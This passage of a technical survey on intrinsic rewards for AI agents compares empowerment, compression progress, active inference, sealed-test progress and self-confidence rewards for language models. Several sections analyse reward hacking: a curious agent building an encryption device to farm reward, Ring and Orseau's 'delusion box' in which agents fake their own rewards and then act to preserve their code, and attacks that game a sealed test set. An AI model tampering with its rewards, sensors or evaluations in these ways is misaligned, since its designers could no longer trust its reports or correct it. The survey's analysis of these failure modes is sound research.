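Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is what follows, and the sum runs over the steps in the sequence. Earlier work showed that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that the divergence between the policies falls to zero and conclude that the agent has maximized its empowerment.

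The conclusion doesn't follow, because I(A; S′) may still be small when the divergence is zero. A divergence is never negative, so variational empowerment is a lower bound on I(A; S′), and the bound is exact when the divergence disappears. Suppose we add a task reward of 1 for each visit to the dark room and 0 for any other room. The optimal policy always goes to the dark room. If the agent at first gives this choice a probability of one quarter, the divergence is 2 bits, and it falls to zero as the agent learns. Variational empowerment has then risen by 2 bits, but the agent has settled in a room where its actions control nothing, even though the switch room offers 3 bits.

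It is also unclear which mutual information the formula uses. If it is the information carried by the optimal policy's actions, it is zero whenever that policy is deterministic, since actions that are certain in advance can't carry information. If it is the most information any actions could carry, learning the optimal policy doesn't change it at a given place. Equal reward also doesn't imply equal policies, because two different actions can be equally good.

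The free energy result has a similar limitation. Hayashi and Takahashi minimize the divergence between behaviour under the optimal policy and the agent's approximation of it by improving the approximation. This minimization therefore describes how the agent learns the policy, while the external reward still determines the policy's goal.

Their proofs also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that computing power is unlimited. They add that maximizing reward often requires control, which is plausible for many tasks. But control is then a means to reward, which doesn't support their further claim that universal agents seek power for its own sake.

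### Do the rewards agree in practice?

Rewards with different formulas might still favour the same behaviour in ordinary environments. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tested this by recording agents as they trained, then calculating each agent's score on three intrinsic objectives. The environments were the Atari games *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a wood-gathering task in *Minecraft*. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one pursued the task reward. The others used random network distillation or the intrinsic curiosity module, with or without the task reward. Seven agents played each Atari game and five played *Minecraft*, giving 26 agent-environment pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps.

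To make the calculations manageable, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. Input entropy measured how varied an agent's images were. Information gain measured how much its experience revealed about which images could follow which. Empowerment measured how much information the actions it took carried about the next image. They also compared each agent with human players by dividing the number of different images both had seen by the number either had seen. The correlations across all 26 pairings were as follows:

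| Objective | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Input entropy and information gain thus tracked human play more closely than the task reward did. But even the most human-like agent shared less than 4% of its images with people on this measure, perhaps partly because the human recordings were much shorter. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the players had received.

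Input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95. We would expect this from Orseau's theory, because the environments were nearly deterministic. More than 80% of the combinations of image and action always led to the same next image. The measure of information gain also counted each kind of transition only once, so an agent that saw more distinct images would usually score higher on both. In *Minecraft*, the random agent scored highest on both, perhaps by turning the camera. We can therefore learn little from this result about environments like the static room, where the two rewards differ most.

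Empowerment correlated less strongly with these two objectives, at 0.66 and 0.55. Even these figures are inflated by the agent that did nothing, which scored lowest on everything. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published scores, the correlation between input entropy and empowerment is −0.29 in *Breakout*, −0.81 in *Seaquest*, −0.82 in *Minecraft* and 0.43 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The correlation between input entropy and information gain stays at 0.90 or above in all four. These figures are rough, because only four to six agents remain in each environment, but they suggest that ranking agents by how much variety they seek often gives a different order from ranking them by how much control they seek.

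Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's September 2026 comparison instead lets each agent pursue its own objective. It also addresses Kiefer's complaint that agents in earlier comparisons could see everything, which left active inference with no uncertainty to resolve. In their grid with two uncertain food sources, each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30. The active inference agent's only preference is to avoid running out of energy.

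The occupancy agent and the active inference agent both act more freely when well fed and head more directly for food when hungry. However, when Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the randomness of the active inference agent so that the two survived for similar lengths of time, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. The designer chooses this level of randomness, and lowering it helped the active inference agent survive longer but kept it closer to one food source. Its visits were about as varied as if it had divided its time evenly among 15 cells at the most random setting and two cells at the least random.

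The empowerment agent also stayed near one food source, so Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe its behavior as qualitatively similar to that of the active inference agent. Some of this similarity comes from the setup. The food sources are eight steps apart, but the empowerment agent looks only five steps ahead. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences from each state and nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. The active inference agent is attracted to a food source because it provides both energy and the only reliable observations. If food, information and control were in different places, the two agents might behave differently.

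### The four rooms compared

In the four-room example, the proposals do lead agents to different rooms. The table lists the earlier results in bits. The compression agent starts without knowing the rules, and its scores cover two visits, before subtracting the bits needed to store the rules. The other agents know the rules, and their scores are per visit, except for interactivity, which is measured over a longer stretch of behaviour. Empowerment and occupancy count only the choices available inside each room.

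| Reward | Dark room | Static room | Pattern room | Switch room | What the agent does in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | 16 | 0 | 8 | 16 | Has no preference once it knows the rules |
| Surprisal | 0 | 8 | 8, then 0 | 0 | Watches static |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 8, then 0 | 0 | Has no preference once it knows the string |
| Expected free energy, uniform preferences (lower is better) | 8 | 8 | 0, then 8 | 8 | Has no preference once it knows the string |
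| Expected free energy, eight zeros at 0.9 (lower is better) | 0.15 | 11.27 | 3.27, then usually 11.32 | 0.15 with switches at zero | Looks at zeros in the dark room or switch room |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Stays near the switches, whether or not it uses them |
| Occupancy | 0 | 8β | 0 | 3α | Varies the switches or watches static, depending on the weights |
| Interactivity | 0 | 0 | 8 | About 300 with 100 remembered settings | Replays a long sequence of settings |

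Only information gain and expected free energy with uniform preferences agree completely. Their scores add up to 8 in every room, so maximizing information gain is the same as minimizing expected free energy. Empowerment and interactivity both favour the switch room, but only interactivity requires the agent to keep changing the switches.

We can explain many of the differences by splitting the entropy of an observation O into three parts, where A is the agent's action and θ the facts it doesn't know:

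H(O) = I(O; A) + I(O; θ | A) + H(O | A, θ)

These parts are control, ignorance that the observation removes, and noise. The switch room offers only control, the first visit to the pattern room only removes ignorance, and the static room contains only noise. Empowerment rewards control, information gain rewards removing ignorance, and surprisal rewards noise as much as it rewards removing ignorance. Furutanpey and Dustdar's reward penalizes noise. When every action has a distinct result, as in the switch room, occupancy weights control by α and noise by β. Compression progress and interactivity don't fit this formula because they depend on patterns across many observations. Active inference adds preferences for particular observations.

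Several of the proposals are therefore versions of one formula with different weights, but the formula doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights, which might seem neutral, give input entropy, the objective that best matched human play in the study by Matusch and colleagues. But in the four rooms, an agent with that reward would get 8 bits per visit from static and at most 3 from the switches.

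## Whether the reward can be earned without understanding the world

An agent rewarded for variety can earn that reward by watching static. Rewarding compression progress avoids this because noise never becomes more compressible. But an agent that can build machines can still earn the reward without understanding the world, by making data that look random at first and later turn out to be simple.

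### The encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the audience. Yudkowsky later described the exchange in a Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*. In the transcript, he grants that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but says the agent would get the most reward by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

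Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent stores all million bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key, the number of zeros (about 20 bits) and a program for the cipher. If that program takes 5,000 bits, the first stream yields a reward of about 995,000 bits. The agent can reuse the program, so each later stream with a new key yields about 999,980 bits.

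This device gives nearly the maximum reward possible in Schmidhuber's scheme. The total reward over a lifetime can't exceed the number of bits that arrive, apart from the length of the first compressor, and the device turns more than 99.9% of those bits into reward. If we added it to the four-room example, it would give almost 8 bits of reward per visit on average, forever, while the original rooms give about 40 bits in a lifetime.

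Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people are bad at guessing what maximizes a formula. They think of sensible activities that score well, such as science and art, while an AI searches through many more possibilities. He calls compression progress Schmidhuber's "one true utility function", which may go further than Schmidhuber intended. The New Atlantis (2009), which reported on the talk live, describes the idea as an explanation of curiosity, art and humour. Either way, the objection applies to any capable agent whose only reward is compression progress.

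### Does the agent already know the stream?

An agent that built the device can still earn the reward, even though it knows that the stream consists of encrypted zeros. One objection is that this agent has nothing left to discover, since Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a desire for data whose regularity "was not yet known". But his formula measures the reward in bits, and knowing the design saves almost none without the key. The device does have to choose the key at random and hide it until the end. If the agent chose the key, it would be part of the agent's history, and a good compressor could use it from the start.

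Unlimited computing time would also defeat the trick. A little more than 128 bits of the stream are enough to single out the right key, so the agent could try every key, find the one that fits and predict everything that followed. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a computer that tested a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer with a realistic limit on computing time, unless the observer has the secret seed. The trick therefore depends on a limit on computing time, and Schmidhuber designed his reward for agents with such limits.

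*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) gives a similar example, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A generator expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent later looks up the seed. The compression progress can be arbitrarily large, but most people would find it very dull.

Looks asks whether it would help to penalize the agent for computing time, as Schmidhuber's second measure does by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. On this measure, a short program that tries every seed is not much worse than one that contains the right seed. Looks calculates that learning the seed then reduces the total by at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n. The reduction is so small partly because printing 2ⁿ bits takes a long time even with the seed.

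The saving is somewhat larger for the million encrypted zeros. If each test takes 128 steps, a program that stores 128 bits of the stream and tries every key takes about 2¹³⁵ steps. A program that stores the key takes about 2²⁰ steps. Revealing the key therefore saves about 115 bits, still far less than a million.

The penalty helps only if the agent can use the slower program, and no computer can run for 2¹³⁵ steps. A real agent would have to keep storing the stream bit by bit, so it would still collect almost a million bits of reward when the key arrived. Looks draws the same conclusion and suggests weighting data differently, so that progress on pseudorandom sequences would earn no reward, while progress on books or human faces would earn some. This would work only because the designer has decided which data matter.

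Finzi and colleagues offer a measure that might do better. They split the shortest description a limited observer can find into a model and an unpredictable remainder, and call the length of the model "epiplexity". Once the agent has the cipher program, decoding another stream adds only a 128-bit key to its model. An agent rewarded for increases in epiplexity would therefore gain about 128 bits per stream instead of a million.

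Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, but it would have two problems as a reward. Its value depends on how much computing time the observer has, and an agent could increase it by running simple programs and studying their output. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few short rules produce moving patterns that an observer with limited computing time can keep learning about for a long time. The agent could go on running such simulations and ignore the world outside its computer.

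Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the paper, but Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have answered the objection in print. If anything, his recent work makes the encryption key look more attractive, because the key almost perfectly fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's most interesting case, in which a new object and the agent's history help explain each other.

An agent would need to understand a good deal of engineering before it could build the device, and until then it would have to earn its reward by learning about the world. But this means that the reward stops encouraging wider learning just when the agent becomes capable.

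This problem would be smaller for an ideal information seeker. The key is the only thing it doesn't know, so it can gain at most 128 bits from each stream, however long. It would gain them from the stream itself, even if the device never revealed the key.

### The delusion box

An agent that controls its own sensors doesn't need to build anything in the outside world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

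Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different goals, and assume that each has explored enough to suspect that the box exists. The first is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which receives its reward as part of its observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. If P is the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box, it will use the box once

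P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be only 67% sure. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still sees the world.

The second agent wants to reach a goal as soon as possible but judges success by its observations, so it programs the box to show the goal already achieved. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can show success in three steps and real success takes ten, the agent prefers to try the box even if there is only a 1% chance that it exists. The third agent gets a reward for each correct prediction, so it has the box show something as predictable as a dark room, which it can do wherever it is.

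Only the fourth agent, a knowledge seeker, has a reason to leave the box alone. It wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future time. If the box overwrites the environment's output with a picture that the agent chose, the agent sees the same picture in every possible environment that contains such a box, so the picture doesn't help it tell those environments apart. To learn which one it is in, the agent has to observe the environment's real output.

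Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge seeker also needs a condition, because *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that this agent may prefer the real environment if the box's programs can't generate random observations. It is one of Orseau's entropy seekers, so a box with its own source of randomness could give it a private noisy TV. Orseau's later information seeker expects no reward from noise, so it should be safe from this too.

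The box also affects rewards that Ring and Orseau didn't consider. If the agent in the four-room example can replace the eight bits it sees with any eight bits it likes, it can produce all 256 possible observations. Its empowerment in every room is then 8 bits, the maximum for an eight-bit sensor, compared with 3 bits in the switch room without the box. An empowerment agent would therefore want to keep the box, even though it gives the agent no new control over the rooms. An active inference agent that prefers eight zeros could use the box to see them in any room. An information seeker would learn nothing from observations it had chosen, so it would still read the string in the pattern room.

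Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so all it can lose is its own code. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The prediction seeker ends up in a similar position, but it needs to watch for threats, and each observation of the real world risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge seeker also needs to survive, but survival alone gives it no reward.

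Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. This goes well beyond their argument about self-deception, since an agent can see the world accurately and still do nothing useful in it. *Model-based Utility Functions* also objects that a knowledge seeker has a very specialized goal, while designers need protection against self-delusion for agents with many different goals. A single goal would be acceptable for a canonical reward, but the designer must still decide how far ahead the agent looks, because Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker counts what it will know at one fixed distance in the future.

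### Progress on a sealed test set

The encrypted stream and the delusion box both work because the agent influences the data that determine its reward. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (June 2026) proposed measuring progress on data that the agent can't influence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once someone optimizes it.

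Let θₜ be the agent's model after t steps, and E(θₜ) its average surprisal on a fixed test set that the agent can't choose, inspect or change. The reward is

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

The reward is negative whenever the model gets worse. Adding up the rewards makes every term cancel except the first and the last:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

If the surprisal falls from 5 to 3, rises to 4 and then falls to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, the improvement from 5 to 2. The agent can't collect more than its net improvement on the test by any route. In Schmidhuber's version, the total also includes the bits that each observation added on arrival, and the encrypted stream inflates that part. With a sealed test set, new observations add nothing to the total, so decoding a million zeros earns reward only if it helps the model predict the test.

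A real test set is a finite sample, so a model may do better on it than it would on the full range of data it represents. Let Δ be the largest such error, in either direction, for any model the agent could reach. The measured surprisal can be too high by at most Δ at the start and too low by at most Δ at the end, so

measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The limit doesn't grow with the number of steps, because only the first and last models matter. If the agent can reach N models, each with a loss between 0 and R, and the test has n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

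Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

Mittal and Gupta capped the loss at about 4.6, measured with natural logarithms. With 1,000 possible models, 512 examples and 95% confidence, the false reward 2Δ is at most about 0.94. A hundred times as many examples would reduce this bound to about 0.094. In their experiments, the error shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, where n is the number of examples, close to the theoretical n^−0.5.

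They also prove that noise can yield only a limited reward. Average surprisal can't fall below the entropy of the data, so the total reward from a noisy part of the test is at most the initial surprisal minus that entropy. In the static room, an agent that initially treats the coins as fair can earn nothing. An agent that initially thinks each coin lands heads three times in four can earn about 1.7 bits per screen by correcting its mistake, but it can earn nothing more after that.

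The proof assistant Lean has checked the cancellation, the limit of 2Δ and the entropy result.

### How the guarantee fails

Mittal and Gupta broke each condition in turn to see how much false reward an agent could collect:

| Change to the scheme | How the agent profits | Measured reward | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses no longer count against the agent | It forgets and relearns the same things | 1.42 | −0.07 |
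| The agent's own data replace the test set | It improves on the data it happens to choose | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The agent trains on the test set | It memorizes 24 examples | 2.39 | −1.50 |

The second row matters most for intrinsic rewards because an agent normally has only its own experience. Progress appeared about 40 times larger on that experience than on the sealed test.

An agent that never sees the test examples can still learn about them from its scores. In another experiment, an attacker proposed changes to a model and saw only the score after each one. After 8,000 tries on a test of 200 examples, its measured progress exceeded its progress on fresh examples by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64. The gap exceeded the allowance in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an attacker that searches so widely can reach models for which the test is much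 less accurate.

Drawing a fresh sample for each score reduced the excess to 1.37. It fell to zero when Mittal and Gupta rounded the scores, released only one score, or used a "ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The attack exceeded the allowance in every run with up to 800 test examples and in none with 3,200 or more. The theorem gives no useful limit for a large neural network that could memorize the whole test.

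### Does the reward help in practice?

The main experiment used puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. A model could train on 24 kinds of puzzle with learnable rules and 8 kinds of pure noise. At each of 5,000 steps, a scheduling algorithm chose what to train on, guided by one of several rewards. Mittal and Gupta then measured how accurately the model filled in the active cells of new grids, averaged over 20 runs.

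| What guided the training | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed test | 0.387 | 22% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 18% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |

Rewarding prediction error did worse than choosing puzzles at random because it spent half its training on noise. Rewarding progress on the sealed test did better than every other method except the one that was told in advance which puzzles were learnable. But it beat random choice by only 0.011 in accuracy and still spent more than a fifth of its training on noise. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that this lead is narrow and put more weight on how well the reward avoids noise. The intrinsic curiosity module spent less time on noise, though it also learned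 less. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reward is hard to fake than that it guides learning much better.

It also tested a choice among 32 sources of training data, which is much simpler than acting in a world. An agent in a world receives its reward through some channel, and a delusion box covering that channel could replace every score with the maximum. The theorem assumes this can't happen, so someone would have to protect both the test and the report of its result.

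### Who chooses the test set?

The theorem holds for any fixed test set and gives no reason to prefer one over another. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that it doesn't certify that the test covers everything a deployer cares about. Changing the test changes the agent's behaviour even though the formula stays the same. In the four-room example, suppose the agent knows all the rules but not the hidden string. Learning the string earns 8 bits if the test consists of visits to the pattern room, but nothing if it consists of visits to the switch room, in which case the agent has no reason to look.

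Strictly speaking, this reward is no longer intrinsic, because it needs data that somebody else has selected and hidden. The designer could instead hide part of the agent's early experience, but would then have to choose where the agent starts and how much to hide. Using every computable environment would avoid choosing particular data, but the designer would need a reference machine to weight the environments.

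A broad test set is still much easier to provide than a reward for every task. The designer has to specify what the agent should be able to predict, but not what it should do with that ability, and the same test set could serve many agents. The proposal is therefore useful to someone who wants a capable learner. It doesn't support the claim that a reward needs no specification, because the choice of test data now specifies much of what a task reward would have specified.

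Once the agent has learned all it can from the test, its reward stops, and the designer has to choose a new test to keep it learning. But the reward lost by forgetting cancels the reward gained by relearning only while the test stays the same. If the designer alternated between two tests, the agent could again gain reward by forgetting and relearning.

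## What agents trained only on intrinsic rewards do

Agents trained only on intrinsic rewards have learned to play video games, stack blocks and solve mathematics problems. Much of this success depends on the training environment, and a reward that works in one environment often fails in another. In the newest experiments, language models receive rewards for confidence in their own answers. Their test scores rise at first, but He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the scores fall again when training on a large set of problems continues.

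### Curiosity as the only reward

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of agents driven by curiosity. It used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two physics simulations and two 3D mazes. Curiosity was the only reward except in the mazes. The curiosity reward, as in the intrinsic curiosity module, was the agent's squared error in predicting features of the next screen.

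The researchers used the game score only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will score well with no other reward. With the signal hidden, losing the last life took the agent back to the opening screen. The agent had seen that screen many times and could predict what followed, so returning there earned little intrinsic reward, and it learned to stay alive.

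The agent scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games with features from the intrinsic curiosity module, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. Beating a random player is a low bar, but when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot also began to walk.

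In *Pong*, the agent's rallies kept getting longer after its score levelled off, because it was maximizing bounces instead of points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well because people design games so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. In *Breakout*, each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. This may also be why the objectives that Matusch and colleagues calculated for 26 agents tracked human play in similar games. Where score and novelty are barely related, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

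The choice of features mattered too. An agent that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment where the researchers compared the methods. In *Super Mario Bros.*, both random and learned features helped an agent trained on one daytime level to explore another, but only learned features helped when the new level was set at night.

The games contained too little noise to distract the agent, so Burda and colleagues built a test with a noisy television. An agent started in one corner of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It never found the room without an added curiosity reward, but usually did with one. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Curiosity was only a bonus on top of the task reward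 in this test. An agent with no other reward would have even less reason to leave the television.

### Avoiding surprise in unstable worlds

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents the opposite reward. Their agent fits a probability model p to the states it has met since the start of the current episode, and its reward for the next state s′ is

r = log p(s′)

The reward is minus the surprisal of the current state under the agent's model, so the reward is highest in familiar states. Each action also changes the model, which determines later rewards, so the agent observes the model's parameters along with the state of the world.

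In *Tetris*, an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise learned to play almost perfectly, as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. New blocks keep falling, so the board fills up with unfamiliar patterns unless the player clears rows. Agents using the intrinsic curiosity module or random network distillation built increasingly varied piles, and their results got worse. In the shooting game *Doom*, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. With the same reward, a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, whereas one that sought novelty jumped off.

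Berseth and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing stable worlds from unstable ones. In a stable world, little happens unless the agent does something skilful, so seeking novelty takes skill and avoiding it takes none. In an unstable world, new things happen anyway, and the agent needs skill to keep them under control. To measure the difference, the researchers compared how varied an agent's states were under each reward with how varied they were when it acted at random. The table gives the differences in estimated entropy:

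| Environment | Seeking novelty, compared with random | Avoiding surprise, compared with random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, "Defend the Line" | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable world. In *Tetris*, an agent that seeks novelty meets hardly more variety than one that acts at random, because the game itself already produces so much. In *Berzerk*, an agent that seeks novelty can find far more variety than a random one.

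The four-room world is stable, so an agent that avoids surprise can stay in the dark. But suppose static filled all four rooms unless the agent kept returning to set the switches to 101. The same agent would then have to discover this routine and keep it up, while an agent rewarded for surprisal could collect its 8 bits by ignoring the switches. The agent that avoids surprise would now be the skilled one, even though neither reward formula had changed.

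Berseth and colleagues chose their main environments for their instability, and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. They argue that the real world is more like *Tetris*, since weather, other agents and decay constantly disturb it. This is plausible for a robot outdoors, but a robot in a quiet storeroom might satisfy the objective by doing nothing.

Rewarding the agent only for avoiding surprise did not always work, even in environments the researchers chose. In a haunted-house maze, enemies chased the agent, which could escape by finding doors to a safe room. It didn't explore enough to get there until the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited places. With the bonus, it accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later. The two rewards can work together because a curiosity reward usually measures novelty against everything the agent has ever seen, while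 this agent measures surprise with a model that starts afresh in each episode.

The designer also influences what the agent finds familiar. Berseth and colleagues note that including or leaving out a sensor changes what surprises the agent, and suggest specifying tasks this way. They also started one *Tetris* agent with a checkerboard in its record of past states, and the agent tried to build one. The record worked much like the prior preferences in active inference.

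### Robots at play

Curious robots tend to throw things around, because the results are hard to predict. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, tried to make a simulated robot arm build things by rewarding orderly arrangements. Their formula lists the horizontal offset between every pair of blocks and rewards repetition in the list:

r = −H(offsets)

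Three scattered blocks usually have three different offsets, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If the blocks stand in an evenly spaced line, two of the three offsets match and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. In a tower, every horizontal offset is zero, so the entropy is zero and the reward is at its maximum. The robot prefers towers because the formula leaves out height. If height were included, a vertical tower would score the same as a line on the table.

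With this reward alone, the robot often arranged the blocks in a line and then stopped touching them for the rest of the episode, as a surprise minimizer might stay in a dark room. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added an estimate of information gain. The robot trained several world models on the same experience and received extra reward where their predictions differed, which suggests there is more to learn.

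After the robot had played with six blocks, the researchers gave it tasks it had never practised. It planned its actions using the world models from its play, without further training. The table shows its success rates:

| Reward during play | Tower of three | Pyramid of five | Moving blocks to set places | Throwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity and information gain | 75% | 49% | 90% | 32% |
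| Regularity only | 64% | 25% | 74% | 21% |
| Information gain only | 40% | 14% | 90% | 49% |
| Random network distillation | 7% | 2% | 91% | 42% |

The robot learned a lot about handling blocks before anyone gave it a task. But different rewards worked best for building and throwing, as we would expect if there is no single best way to prepare for every task. Rewarding regularity helped most with tasks that required regular structures.

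In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) studied curiosity in a simulated robot that learned to obey commands such as "push red cube". They trained the robot on 60 of the 180 possible combinations of six verbs, six colours and five objects, and tested it on the other 120. Besides a reward for obeying, the robot received rewards for varied movements and for information gain.

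After 60,000 rounds of training, the robot carried out 85.1% of the new commands correctly, compared with 41% without the curiosity reward. Without curiosity it reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity mainly made learning faster. A simulated tutor also helped by telling the robot what it had done whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even if it had been given a different command. A curious robot that happened to push the wrong object would still learn the words for what it had done. The size of the vocabulary mattered even more than curiosity. When the researchers reduced it to 48 possible commands and again trained the robot on a third of them, success on new commands fell to 29%.

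In September 2026, Belikov still treated it as an open question whether intrinsic rewards can lead agents to communicate, cooperate, play or learn by watching others. He proposes testing agents in a world with limited energy, where an agent can't settle into one comfortable routine because it would run out. The *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) sets out a reward for learning progress, combined with costs, for agents with limited senses, actions and computing power. The 2026 experiments by Furutanpey and Dustdar and by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote took place in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than *Super Mario Bros.*

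### Language models that trust their own answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Developers often improve its reasoning by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions. In 2025, several groups replaced the known solutions with signals from the model itself, assuming that a confident answer is more likely to be right.

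One such signal is agreement among the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Entropy minimization instead rewards the model for having low uncertainty about each token it writes.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty, which is the average divergence of the model's predictions p from a uniform distribution U over all tokens:

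self-certainty = average of D(U‖p) over the tokens in the answer

If there were only four possible tokens, a prediction of 70% for one and 10% for each of the others would score 0.62 bits. A prediction of 97% and 1% for each of the others would score 2.99 bits. Their method, Intuitor, works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same problem.
2. Calculate the self-certainty of each answer.
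3. Subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Make answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, and compared it with one trained to give correct answers to the same problems:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
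|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The model trained on self-certainty did almost as well at mathematics and better at code, though it saw no correct solutions during this training. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before this training, it had mostly written repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. It probably knew much of the mathematics already and needed to learn how to write a proper answer.

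### How confidence leads to collapse

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the most common answer in a sample can be wrong. A small sample may not reflect the answer the model produces most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. Taking more samples solves the first problem. The second is more serious because training reinforces the error, and it is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision.

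He and colleagues work out how this happens. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, with a strength β. If p is the probability that the model gives the most common answer, a complete update multiplies that answer's odds by a fixed factor:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and each update doubles the odds of the wrong answer. After ten updates, it gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time and the right one 0.07% of the time. If the 40% answer had been right, the same training would have made the model almost perfect on this problem. A real training step makes only part of this update, but He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving its initially most probable answer, provided that this answer remains the most probable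 and each step increases its probability. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards for confidence.

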